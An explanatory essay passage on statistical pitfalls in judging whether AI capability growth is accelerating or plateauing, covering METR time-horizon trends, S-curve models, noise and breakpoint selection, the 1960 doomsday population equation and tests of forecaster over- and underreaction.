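The yearly gain grows about eightfold between years 1 and 4, although the underlying progress is steady. After year 5, that same progress seems to slow.

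Real scores have jumped by even more. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for one-year gains of 48.9 percentage points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 67.3 points on SWE-bench, which tests whether AI can fix faults in real software. A gain of 67.3 points has to cross the steep middle of the curve. The odds of success rise 26-fold if the score goes from about 16% to 84%, but more than 200-fold if it goes from 1% to 68%. The number of points alone isn't enough to work out how much ability rose, let alone whether it rose faster than the year before.

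An analyst can straighten the curve by converting each score p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which rise in a straight line if ability does. But this works only if scores can range from 0% to 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, and that faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%. If the progress in the table were on a four-option test, the log-odds would rise by 0.11, 0.25, 0.47 and 0.70 in the first four years. The false acceleration would remain after the conversion unless the analyst first corrected for guessing.

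### A new S-curve before the old one ends

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, suggest that recent AI progress combines two S-curves. One is the ability of the basic language model, and the other is the reasoning skill that developers began to train separately in 2024. The two multiply each other:

ability = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where γ₁ and γ₂ measure how much each one contributes.

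In the following example, an older technology levels off at 100, and a newer one eventually multiplies the total by ten. The total in year t is 100 × σ(t − 1) × [1 + 9σ(2(t − 5))].

| Year | Older technology | Multiplier from the newer one | Total | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 1.0 | 27 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 1.0 | 50 | 86% |
| 2 | 73 | 1.0 | 75 | 49% |
| 3 | 88 | 1.2 | 102 | 37% |
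| 4 | 95 | 2.1 | 197 | 93% |
| 5 | 98 | 5.5 | 540 | 174% |
| 6 | 99 | 8.9 | 887 | 64% |
| 7 | 100 | 9.8 | 981 | 11% |

By year 5, an observer has seen growth rise from 37% to 93% to 174%, which looks just like the start of an explosion, but by year 7 growth has fallen to 11%.

This effect depends on the "1 +" in the formula. When two S-curves are multiplied, the growth rate of the total is the sum of their separate growth rates. Both rates can only fall, so their sum can only fall too. Ge and colleagues' theorem covers this simpler case, in which growth steps down as each curve passes its midpoint and stops after the last one. Such overlapping curves can make a slowdown look like steady exponential growth, but they cannot produce an acceleration. The growth rate rises only if the new technology contributes almost nothing at first, as reasoning does in the full formula, and then becomes important.

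An acceleration of this kind is real while it lasts, but it involves no feedback if researchers would have invented the new technique just as soon without AI's help. If AI systems helped them find it, and it in turn makes the next technique arrive sooner, the succession of S-curves would be self-accelerating. The chart can look the same in year 5 in both cases.

### How often noise looks like acceleration

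Suppose an ability grows at a constant rate of two doublings a year. An analyst compares two successive years, using six measurements from each, taken two months apart. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, so a typical reading is about 40% too high or 30% too low.

The analyst measures ability in doublings, which makes the true trend a straight line with a slope of 2, and fits a line to each year separately. The slope of the best-fitting line is

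b = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where tᵢ is the date of a measurement in years, yᵢ is its value, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages for that year. The slope is right on average, but its standard error is the standard deviation of the noise divided by the square root of Σ(tᵢ − t̄)². The six dates lie 1, 3 and 5 twelfths of a year on either side of their midpoint, so

Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² = 2 × (1 + 9 + 25)/144 ≈ 0.486,

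and the standard error is 0.5/√0.486, or about 0.72 doublings a year.

Growth appears to have sped up by at least half if b₂ − 1.5b₁ is zero or more. That quantity has a mean of 2 − 3 = −1 and, if the errors are independent, a standard deviation of 0.72 × √(1 + 1.5²), or about 1.29. To reach zero, it must land at least 1/1.29 = 0.77 standard deviations above its mean. If the errors are also normally distributed, that happens about 22% of the time. Halving the noise raises the threshold to 1.55 standard deviations and lowers the chance to 6%.

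A stricter test would give the analyst fewer false alarms, but she would then miss real changes. Suppose growth really does rise from 2 to 4 doublings a year. The difference between the two measured slopes has a standard deviation of 0.72 × √2, or about 1.01. To limit false alarms to 5%, she should announce an acceleration only if the measured difference exceeds 1.645 × 1.01 = 1.67. The true difference is 2, but because of noise, she detects the acceleration only about 63% of the time. The next table shows how her choice of false-alarm rate affects what she finds.

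| False alarms when growth is steady | Detects a rise from 2 to 4 | Detects a rise from 2 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36% | 9% |
| 5% | 63% | 25% |
| 20% | 87% | 56% |
| 38% | 95% | 75% |

A non-significant result at the 5% level is poor evidence that growth is steady, because the test would miss a 50% increase in the growth rate three times out of four.

An apparent acceleration is still some evidence of a real one. The second slope is at least 1.5 times the first in 78% of cases where the growth rate has doubled, and in 22% of cases where it hasn't changed. Someone who had put the chance of a doubling at 10%, with steady growth as the only alternative, should raise it to about 28% after seeing such a result.

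Lengthening the windows reduces false alarms more than measuring more often does. Measuring every month instead of every two lowers the standard error from 0.72 to 0.50 and the false-alarm rate from 22% to 13%. Keeping the two-month spacing but comparing two-year windows lowers the standard error to 0.25 and the false-alarm rate to about 1%, but the analyst will then take longer to detect a real acceleration.

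### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

The calculation assumes that the analyst decided in advance where to divide the data. But people usually look at a chart first and then ask when growth picked up. Every extra date they consider raises the chance that noise alone will produce a striking result.

Dividing the same twelve measurements after the fourth instead of the sixth raises the chance of an apparent 1.5-fold acceleration from 22% to 31%, because a slope based on only four points is very uncertain. An analyst who tries every possible division and reports the one showing the most acceleration will be fooled even more often. A longer record also allows more comparisons. Someone with six years of data could compare the first year with the second, the third with the fourth and the fifth with the sixth. If each comparison has a 22% chance of showing a false acceleration, the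 chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.78³, or just over half.

An ordinary significance test does not correct for this, because it assumes the date was fixed beforehand. A better check is to simulate data with no acceleration, run the same search on them and count the false alarms. Ho and colleagues did this for the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their procedure fitted a line with one bend, estimated the bend's date from the data, and counted the result as an acceleration if the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a set threshold.

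In simulations where ability growth accelerated, the procedure usually detected the change within two or three months if noise was moderate. But it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations without an acceleration, on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if the procedure detected every real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times (1/0.38) as likely with an acceleration as without one. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

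Noise affected detection time much more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half its usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long, while a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

When Ho and colleagues ran the search on real AI models, they found a bend in April 2024. The slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units of ability a year, a 1.95-fold increase that just missed their twofold threshold. Kwa and colleagues had found a similar change in time horizons, which went from doubling every seven months to every four. That agreement makes a fluke less likely, but the two measures cover some of the same models, so chance variation in those models affects both. The usual explanation is reasoning models, but OpenAI didn't release the first of those until September 2024, five months after the bend, so the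 search may have detected a real change in growth but got the date wrong.

The choice of a starting or cut-off date can have a similar effect. Ho and colleagues show that a straight-line forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They say they picked that month because reasoning models were about to appear, which made the forecast look as bad as possible. A reader who saw only the chart might take the result as typical of such forecasts.

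### Record-setting systems

Many charts of AI progress show only the models that set a record when they came out. Ge and colleagues, for example, analyse the 15 record-setters among 28 models that METR had tested. This is reasonable for showing what the best AI can do. But the best of a large group tends to be further above average than the best of a small one, so the record can start to rise faster just because companies release more models.

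Suppose the average new model improves by 2 doublings a year, and individual models vary around that average with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. The best of two models is typically 0.56 standard deviations above average, and the best of twenty is 1.87 above. If the number of models released every two months rises from two to twenty over a year, the record gains another 0.5 × (1.87 − 0.56), or about 0.65 doublings. The record therefore grows by about 2.65 doublings that year, a third faster than the average model.

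If the variation comes from measurement error, the extra gain isn't real, and retesting the record-holders would remove most of it. If the models really do differ, the best available AI has improved faster, but because there were more attempts. Going from twenty models to two hundred would add less than going from two to twenty did, and once the number of releases stops growing, the record goes back to improving by 2 doublings a year.

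### A changing mix of tests

An index of several skills can speed up even when none of the skills does. If coding ability grows by 3 doublings a year and visual ability by 1, an index that weights them equally grows by 2. If the people who maintain it gradually replace the visual tests with coding tests, its growth rises to 3 doublings a year.

Such shifts can happen unintentionally. In Ho and colleagues' method, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves gives it about double the weight. Their collection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Models have different strengths, and Claude models did better than their overall ability would predict on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images. An index with more coding tests would therefore show Claude models improving faster.

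Time horizons have a related problem, because a task that takes people ten times as long is not always much harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* estimated the difficulty of METR's 228 tasks from the results of 26 AI systems. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the time people needed, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

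Suppose each doubling of task length normally adds one unit of difficulty, but only a quarter of a unit between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose ability improves by two units a year normally quadruples its horizon in that time. The stretch from 2 to 30 minutes is 3.9 doublings long but adds only about one unit of difficulty, so the system's horizon grows 15-fold in about six months while its ability improves at the same pace as before.

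This distortion seems to have had little effect on METR's published trend. METR's method assumes that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of task length, which smooths over the flat stretch. Its estimates are almost identical to a direct measure of ability, so the flat stretch did not produce the exponential growth in its chart. The risk is greater for future tests, because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours and nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising evenly beyond that. Steady progress will look like a sudden acceleration if difficulty starts to rise more slowly, and like a slowdown if it starts to rise faster.

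### The 1960 population forecast

The data behind the 1960 population forecast did show a real acceleration. World population had grown faster and faster for centuries when von Foerster and his co-authors, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, fitted their curve to 24 estimates, the last of them for 1958. Their equation was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, which is mid-November 2026, the bottom of the fraction approaches zero and N goes to infinity. The percentage growth rate is 0.99/(2026.87 − t), so it is almost exactly proportional to the population. They explained this by cooperation. In most species, crowding makes life harder, but people can communicate and work together, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive.

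The table compares the equation with the number of people who were actually alive.

| Year | Population from the equation (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| Mid-2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years the equation's population figures were slightly too low. *Papers on World Population* lists Umpleby's 1987 article "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". According to Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, population was still ahead of the equation in 1994, halfway to the date.

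Yet the growth rate had peaked long before, at 2.1% in 1963 according to the World Bank series in FRED's *Population Growth for World*. Our World in Data's *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* reports that the rate had fallen below 1% by 2020, and Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives a projection of 0.83% for 2026.

The equation stayed close to the actual population for so long partly because it first underestimated growth and later overestimated it. For 1963 it implies growth of only 1.55% a year, well below the actual rate, and by 1970 the world had about 13% more people than the equation gave. The actual growth rate dropped below the equation's rising one in the mid-1970s, but the equation's population figure took about two decades to catch up.

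Von Foerster and his co-authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used the equation to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. These margins measure only how precisely the data determine the date if the equation holds. They make the forecast look increasingly certain as they shrink, but they leave out the chance that the equation will stop holding. The equation also fails when run backwards, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

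Other equations also fit the population data. *End of the world in 2026?* notes that a curve with a doomsday around 2100 matches reasonably well, although it implies growth of about 0.8% in 1960, which was below the actual rate. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* offers a stronger alternative, which adds a ceiling to the original equation and still fits reasonably well. The good fit of the 1960 version was therefore poor evidence that population had no ceiling.

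The authors probably didn't believe in the date. *Time* reported when the paper came out that von Foerster did not expect an infinite population. Rocha (2026) argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that von Foerster expected some kind of limit to intervene. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, sees both showmanship in the paper and a serious argument that people should deliberately lower the birth rate.

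The population estimates could not have shown whether people would do so, because they recorded how many people there were, not how many children parents wanted or whether they could get contraception. MacEachern found a letter in von Foerster's papers from a woman in Nova Scotia who had read about the forecast in November 1960. She told him that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wished for. Shendruk reports that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was when she wrote.

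## Whether AI progress is levelling off

METR's measurements up to November 2026 show no levelling off. The time horizons of leading AI models have been doubling faster than they did before 2024. An analysis from February 2026 put the turning point in June 2025. Its simplest version has failed, but a second version by the same researchers is harder to test. The measurements can't rule out a higher ceiling, because growth towards a distant ceiling looks almost the same as growth without one. Announcing a plateau too early and expecting a spurt to last are both persistence errors.

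### Why early data reveal so little about a ceiling

Logistic growth slows very little at first. Suppose a time horizon starts at 1 hour and would double every six months without a ceiling. If the ceiling is 100 hours, the horizon reaches 10 hours after about 21 months, and by then its doubling time has lengthened only from 6 months to 6.7.

| Years since the start | Ceiling of 20 hours | Ceiling of 100 hours | No ceiling |
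|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 hours | 3.9 hours | 4 hours |
| 2 | 9.1 hours | 13.9 hours | 16 hours |
| 3 | 15 hours | 39 hours | 64 hours |
| 4 | 19 hours | 72 hours | 256 hours |

After two years, the 100-hour ceiling has lowered the horizon by only 13%, which is much less than the uncertainty in measurements of single models. For example, METR (2026) put the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025, at 2.3 times the best estimate. But after two more years, the horizon without a ceiling is three and a half times as long as the one with it.

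### Spain's first lockdown

Even a visible slowdown is poor evidence of a ceiling. *Predictability* (Castro, Ares and colleagues, 2020) examined whether anyone could have forecast the peak of Spain's first COVID-19 wave while cases were still rising.

In their model, a share q of the people who could catch the virus go into confinement each day, and a share p of those in confinement leave it. Before the lockdown, infections grow at the rate (R₀ − 1) × m, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects and m is the daily rate at which infected people recover or die. After the lockdown, the growth rate gradually moves towards

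(R₀ × p/(p + q) − 1) × m.

The curve bends whether this number is negative or positive. The epidemic shrinks if it is negative and goes back to exponential growth at a slower rate if it is positive, at least until few people are left to infect.

With values that Castro and colleagues took from the Spanish data, infections double every 1.7 days before the lockdown and eventually every 31 days after it. A chart would show a sharp slowdown, even though the epidemic was still growing. But if the share of people leaving confinement each day were 0.3% instead of 0.7%, the epidemic would shrink.

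Castro and colleagues fitted the model to cases up to 29 March 2020, about two and a half weeks after schools closed. It matched the past well, but the 95% range of its forecasts ran from a flattening curve to continued exponential growth. The estimated chance that the measures would bring about a peak was only 26%. The peak came around 18 April. The forecast may still have been reasonable, because the government tightened the lockdown on 30 March, which Castro and colleagues think may have played an important part in bringing about the peak.

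Better data would not have removed the uncertainty. Castro and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted the model to noise-free data from its growing phase, but a wide range of futures still fit. Adding more days of data did not always narrow the range.

A slowdown in AI would be just as hard to interpret. If time horizons went from doubling every four months to doubling every eight, that could be the start of a plateau or a change to slower exponential growth.

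### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first pays skilled people to do each task and records how long the successful ones take. Then each AI model attempts every task about eight times. Kwa and colleagues fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that models reach 80% success only on tasks four to six times shorter than their 50% horizon. If the factor is five, o3, with its 110-minute horizon, has an 80% chance of completing a 22-minute task and a 20% chance of completing one that takes about nine hours.

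The second step is to plot the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. The horizons ranged from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% range of 166 to 240.

The doubling time is more certain than any single horizon. If METR's tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long by a similar factor, which moves the whole line up without making it steeper. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by allowing for errors in the human times. A plausible error could change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. One untested possibility is that METR gave the hardest tasks to its fastest workers. In that case, the recorded times for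 those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

### An S-curve through the same points

In February 2026 Ge and colleagues argued that the same data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. Their data run from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released in November 2025. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve and found that its inflection point, where the curve stops steepening halfway to its ceiling, lay far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted

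horizon = γ × σ(δ₁ × release date + δ₂),

where γ is the ceiling, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025.

That date implies a low ceiling. The horizon of o3, released seven weeks earlier, was about 110 minutes, and the ceiling would be about twice that, or roughly four hours.

Their two-part model multiplies basic ability by reasoning skill. They tried three shapes for the components: S-curves, exponentials and flexible curves (splines). With S-curves, the model puts the inflection point for basic ability at 21 November 2024, shortly after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and the one for reasoning at 6 June 2026. The S-curve version's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levels off.

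Ge and colleagues' theorem about successive S-curves concerns the product of k of them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα), with α at least 2.

Each σ starts out growing at a rate of 1, so with three technologies the total grows at a rate of about 3, then 2, then 1, then 0 as they mature. Between the first midpoint and the last, the total is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²),

which on a logarithmic chart is a curve that keeps getting flatter.

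Growth stops once the last technology matures, but the theorem can't show that reasoning is the last one. Ge and colleagues accept this and leave the question to people who know the field. The theorem also implies that doubling times should lengthen, but METR's have shortened. Only the full model, which allows a temporary acceleration, could account for this shortening.

Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they want to show how fragile such forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own. They acknowledge that they tested their curves only on the data used to fit them, and that their two-part model has more adjustable parameters than METR's. They also acknowledge that the model assumes its two components multiply and leaves out other sources of progress, such as better training data.

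### Minutes and logarithms

The single S-curve and METR's line lead to different conclusions largely because they were fitted differently. Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve that minimises squared errors in the horizon itself, while METR minimises squared errors in the horizon's logarithm.

Suppose a curve gives GPT-2 a horizon of 20 seconds instead of 2, and a recent model 180 minutes instead of 160. The first figure is ten times the correct one, and the second is 12.5% too high. But in minutes the errors are 0.3 and 20, so the second squared error is about 4,400 times the first. On a logarithmic scale, the first squared error is about 380 times the second. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, while a fit in logarithms gives every model similar weight.

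Relying on the last few models is risky when their measurements are noisy. Suppose five models, released six months apart, have true horizons of 12.5, 25, 50, 100 and 200 minutes. If METR measures the last one 25% too low, at 150 minutes, the measured gains are 12.5, 25, 50 and 50 minutes. Growth in minutes then seems to have stopped speeding up, as it would at an inflection point. On a logarithmic chart, the last model is only 0.4 doublings below the trend line, well within the usual error for one model.

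Ge and colleagues also report how far each curve misses the horizons on average, apparently in squared minutes:

| Curve | What the fitting procedure optimised | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Squared error in the horizon | 27 |
| Two S-curves | Probability of the task results | 204 |
| METR's exponential | Squared error in the logarithm of the horizon | 340 |
| Two splines | Probability of the task results | 512 |
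| Two exponentials | Probability of the task results | 2,875 |

The single S-curve was bound to do well, since it is the only model fitted to minimise the error in minutes. The last row shows how misleading the comparison can be. The model with two exponentials includes METR's curve as a special case, in which reasoning contributes nothing. If both had been fitted to minimise the error in minutes, the more flexible model could not have done worse, yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

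The right scale depends on the question. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI ability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement, as one degree does for temperature. Whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" can therefore depend on the measure. But the logarithmic scale is the natural choice for the narrower question of whether the percentage growth of time horizons has slowed, because the slope of a curve on that scale shows its growth rate.

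### A cautious reading in August 2025

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that time horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but that the doubling time was around 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. It would have been tempting to extrapolate this speed-up and expect the next doubling time to be even shorter.

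Greenblatt noticed that a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the historical rate, could explain the change. He forecast doubling times of about 170 days for the next two years, roughly halfway between the recent doubling time and the historical one. He had also thought a much bigger jump was possible in 2025, and because it hadn't happened, he lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%.

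This was a sensible way to treat a handful of noisy points. He accepted that growth had probably sped up but didn't assume that all of the increase would last, and he gave a specific alternative that could be tested against later models.

### How the forecasts fared

Within weeks of the S-curve paper, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) provided the first useful check, an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The table starts from o3's 110-minute horizon in April 2025 and calculates what each growth rate would have produced by February 2026.

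| Assumption | Horizon in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | Less than about 4 hours |
| Doubling every 207 days (METR's original trend) | 4.9 hours |
| Doubling every 170 days (Greenblatt) | 6.1 hours |
| Doubling every 110 days (METR's November update) | 11.8 hours |
| Measured for Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (95% range 5.3 to 66) |

The single S-curve is clearly wrong, since even the bottom of the measured range is above its ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that ceiling, with a horizon of about five hours, before the paper appeared. Greenblatt's forecast is within the range, but it looks too slow given the November update. The original trend falls just outside the range. This is only weak evidence against the trend, because METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements.

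The range for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12 hours literally. In the January version of the task set, only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had times measured by having people do them, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

The model with two S-curves is harder to judge, because the plateau it predicted comes after July 2026. A doubling time of 3.6 months counts against it, but a trend fitted over a long period can hide a slowdown in the last few months. Ge and colleagues also allow that a new breakthrough could restart growth, so continued progress would refute only the assumption that none was coming.

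### Whether longer horizons mean greater ability

Time horizons could keep doubling while ability levelled off, if longer tasks stopped being much harder for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Drew Nguyen and William Fithian found one such range in METR's tasks, between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stays flat as tasks get longer.

METR's formula assumes an even rise in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian instead used a flexible curve, shared by all the AI systems, and let the results determine its shape. They tested both versions on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Their curve predicted success better on all 12 measures of accuracy they tried, mainly because of systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For some of these systems, the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% range.

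A system with a 15-minute horizon is therefore only slightly more capable than one with a 4-minute horizon, although its horizon is almost four times as long. The leading models moved through this range between GPT-4, in 2023, and the reasoning models of late 2024, so some of the growth in their measured horizons may have reflected little gain in ability.

The stretch does not hide a plateau, however. Nguyen and Fithian's direct measure of ability has a squared correlation of 0.996 with METR's published horizons, so ability on METR's tasks rose in nearly the same straight line as the logarithm of the horizon. This continued up to the last model in the data, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which METR added in May 2026. For the strongest systems, the old and new methods gave almost the same results.

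Nguyen and Fithian also found that repeated attempts add less information than they seem to. If attempts were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task would be expected to have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. Running a model more often on the same few long tasks will therefore do little to show whether progress has slowed. New long tasks would help more, if someone can measure how long people take to complete them.

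### Tasks that need judgment

Progress could also level off in some kinds of work and not in others. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. This works best when a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use for choices such as which research direction to pursue, because success may take months to judge.

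METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, including some of this kind. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of their designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that models are weak at such tasks, but not that their progress has slowed. A model that always fails scores zero however close it is to succeeding, so the first set of results does not show how fast models are improving. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks than on tidy ones but had improved at a similar pace on both, with no plateau specific to the messier tasks.

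Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger case for slow progress outside benchmarks, using data on how OpenAI and Google use AI for their own research. He looks at the length of real tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The lengths extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so at METR's latest pace, real work would be a year and a half behind the benchmark. Part of the gap may come from who timed the tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix problems in METR's own software. If the companies timed tasks by their own experts, they would measure much shorter horizons than METR does for AI of the same ability.

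Naam also found that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A difference in timing would not explain this, but noise alone can make growth look slow over a period as short as four months. If the slower growth persists, it will be good evidence that METR's chart overstates how fast AI is improving at real research. It would not be evidence of a plateau, since the internal horizon was still growing.

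## How to tell which mistake a forecaster is making

A growth forecast can be too low because the forecaster compounded badly, expected growth to fade, or was unlucky. The size of the error doesn't show which. Researchers learn more by comparing her errors with her earlier revisions, with simple forecasting rules and with her own answers about growth rates, and by checking whether the errors change direction when growth does. Any one of these tests can mislead, so researchers need several of them and more than one episode.

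### Errors and revisions

People often forecast the same outcome more than once. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, used this to test how well forecasters respond to news. Their test fits the line

error = a + b × revision,

where the revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the outcome minus the new forecast. If forecasters use news well, their revisions don't help to predict their errors, and the slope b is zero. A positive slope means that outcomes tend to lie further in the direction of the revision, so the revisions were too small. A negative slope means that they were too large.

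In the following example, a forecaster predicts a growth rate for each of four years and revises each prediction once.

| Year | First forecast | Revised forecast | Outcome | Revision (points) | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 47% | +10 | +7 |
| 2 | 40% | 44% | 46% | +4 | +2 |
| 3 | 44% | 40% | 38% | −4 | −2 |
| 4 | 45% | 35% | 32% | −10 | −3 |

Because the revisions average zero, the slope is the sum of each revision times its error, divided by the sum of the squared revisions:

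b = (70 + 8 + 8 + 30)/(100 + 16 + 16 + 100) = 116/232 = 0.5.

When she raised a forecast by 10 points, she should have raised it by about 15. The average error, a, is 1 point, so she also guesses slightly too low whatever the news. A forecaster with a slope of zero could still guess far too low every time, so anyone studying growth should look at both the slope and the average error.

A compounding error can also look like underreaction in this test. Suppose a forecaster predicts the value in five years of a quantity that is now 100, and adds the same amount each year instead of compounding. When growth rises from 40% to 50% a year, she raises her forecast from 300 to 350. If the new rate lasts, the outcome is 759 and her error is 409. When growth falls from 50% to 40%, she lowers her forecast from 350 to 300. If that rate lasts, the outcome is 538 and her error is 238. The two revisions,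 +50 and −50, differ by 100, so the slope is (409 − 238)/100, or about 1.7, even though she fully adjusted to the new growth rate each time. If she had forecast the growth rate itself, the slope would be zero.

### Groups and individuals

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the test mainly to groups' average forecasts and found widespread underreaction. For American inflation, the slope was about 1.2, so the average forecast moved only 45% (1/2.2) as far as it should have.

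Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, also ran the test on individuals. They used 22 series of forecasts about the economy and interest rates from two long-running American surveys, each with around 40 professional forecasters at a time. The slope for the group average was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so in nine, but the slope for individuals was negative in 14, and significantly so in eight. Some of their results are below.

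| Forecast | Slope for the group average | Slope for individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 0.71 | −0.16 |
| Size of the economy (nominal GDP) | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Ten-year government bond rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government spending | −0.43 | −0.59 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |

In the first two rows, the group underreacts although its members overreact. This can happen when forecasters have different information. Suppose each has a private clue about how much growth will change, and the clues are so unreliable that someone with a clue of +20 points should expect a rise of only 10. If she overreacts by 50%, roughly Bordalo and colleagues' estimate of the bias, she forecasts a rise of 15. On average the outcome is then 5 points below her forecast, so her slope is −5/15, or about −0.33.

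Now suppose growth actually rises by 10 points. Some clues are too high and others too low, but in a large group they average +10. Each person forecasts three-quarters of the change their clue suggests, so the average forecast is a rise of 7.5 points. That is 2.5 points too low, so the group's slope is 2.5/7.5, or about +0.33. Each person reacts too strongly to their own clue and not at all to other people's clues.

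The difference shrinks when forecasters share more of their information. The group average underreacts less for long-term interest rates, and Bordalo and colleagues suggest this is because everyone can see the same market prices. By the same logic, a group whose members all follow one published chart should behave more like a single person. A panel's average forecast is therefore poor evidence of how its members think, unless we know how much information they share.

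### Other reasons for a slope

*Learning About the Long Run* (Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) offers a different explanation for underreaction. The test assumes that forecasters know how the economy works, including how long each change tends to last. Real forecasters have to learn this from the data, and Farmer and colleagues show that even a perfectly rational learner can fail the test for decades.

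In one simulation, rational forecasters started with some belief about how persistent interest rates are and updated it every quarter. Those who initially expected too little persistence appeared to underreact, and those who expected too much appeared to overreact. After 70 years of data, their beliefs were still far from the truth, because quarterly ups and downs contain little information about where a series will go in the long run.

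Real forecasters had good reason to start with the wrong belief. In 1951 American interest rates had been stable for most of the country's history, so few people could have foreseen the long rise and fall that followed. This explanation competes with the idea that private information makes groups underreact. The evidence that individuals overreact still stands, and Farmer and colleagues say their model could include such a bias. But the explanation means that a slope doesn't prove irrationality, particularly for a technology with only a few years of data.

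Mistakes in recording forecasts can create a false negative slope. If a forecaster means 40% but enters 45%, her revision is 5 points too high and her error 5 points too low. Juodis and Kučinskas (2023), in *Quantifying noise in survey expectations*, estimate that random variation between forecasters accounts for 10% to 30% of the mean squared error in professional inflation forecasts. Recording mistakes would have to cause most of that variation to explain the negative slopes, and Juodis and Kučinskas consider this unlikely. Bordalo and colleagues also found negative slopes when they compared errors in forecasts for one quarter with revisions to forecasts for another, which prevents one wrong entry from affecting both.

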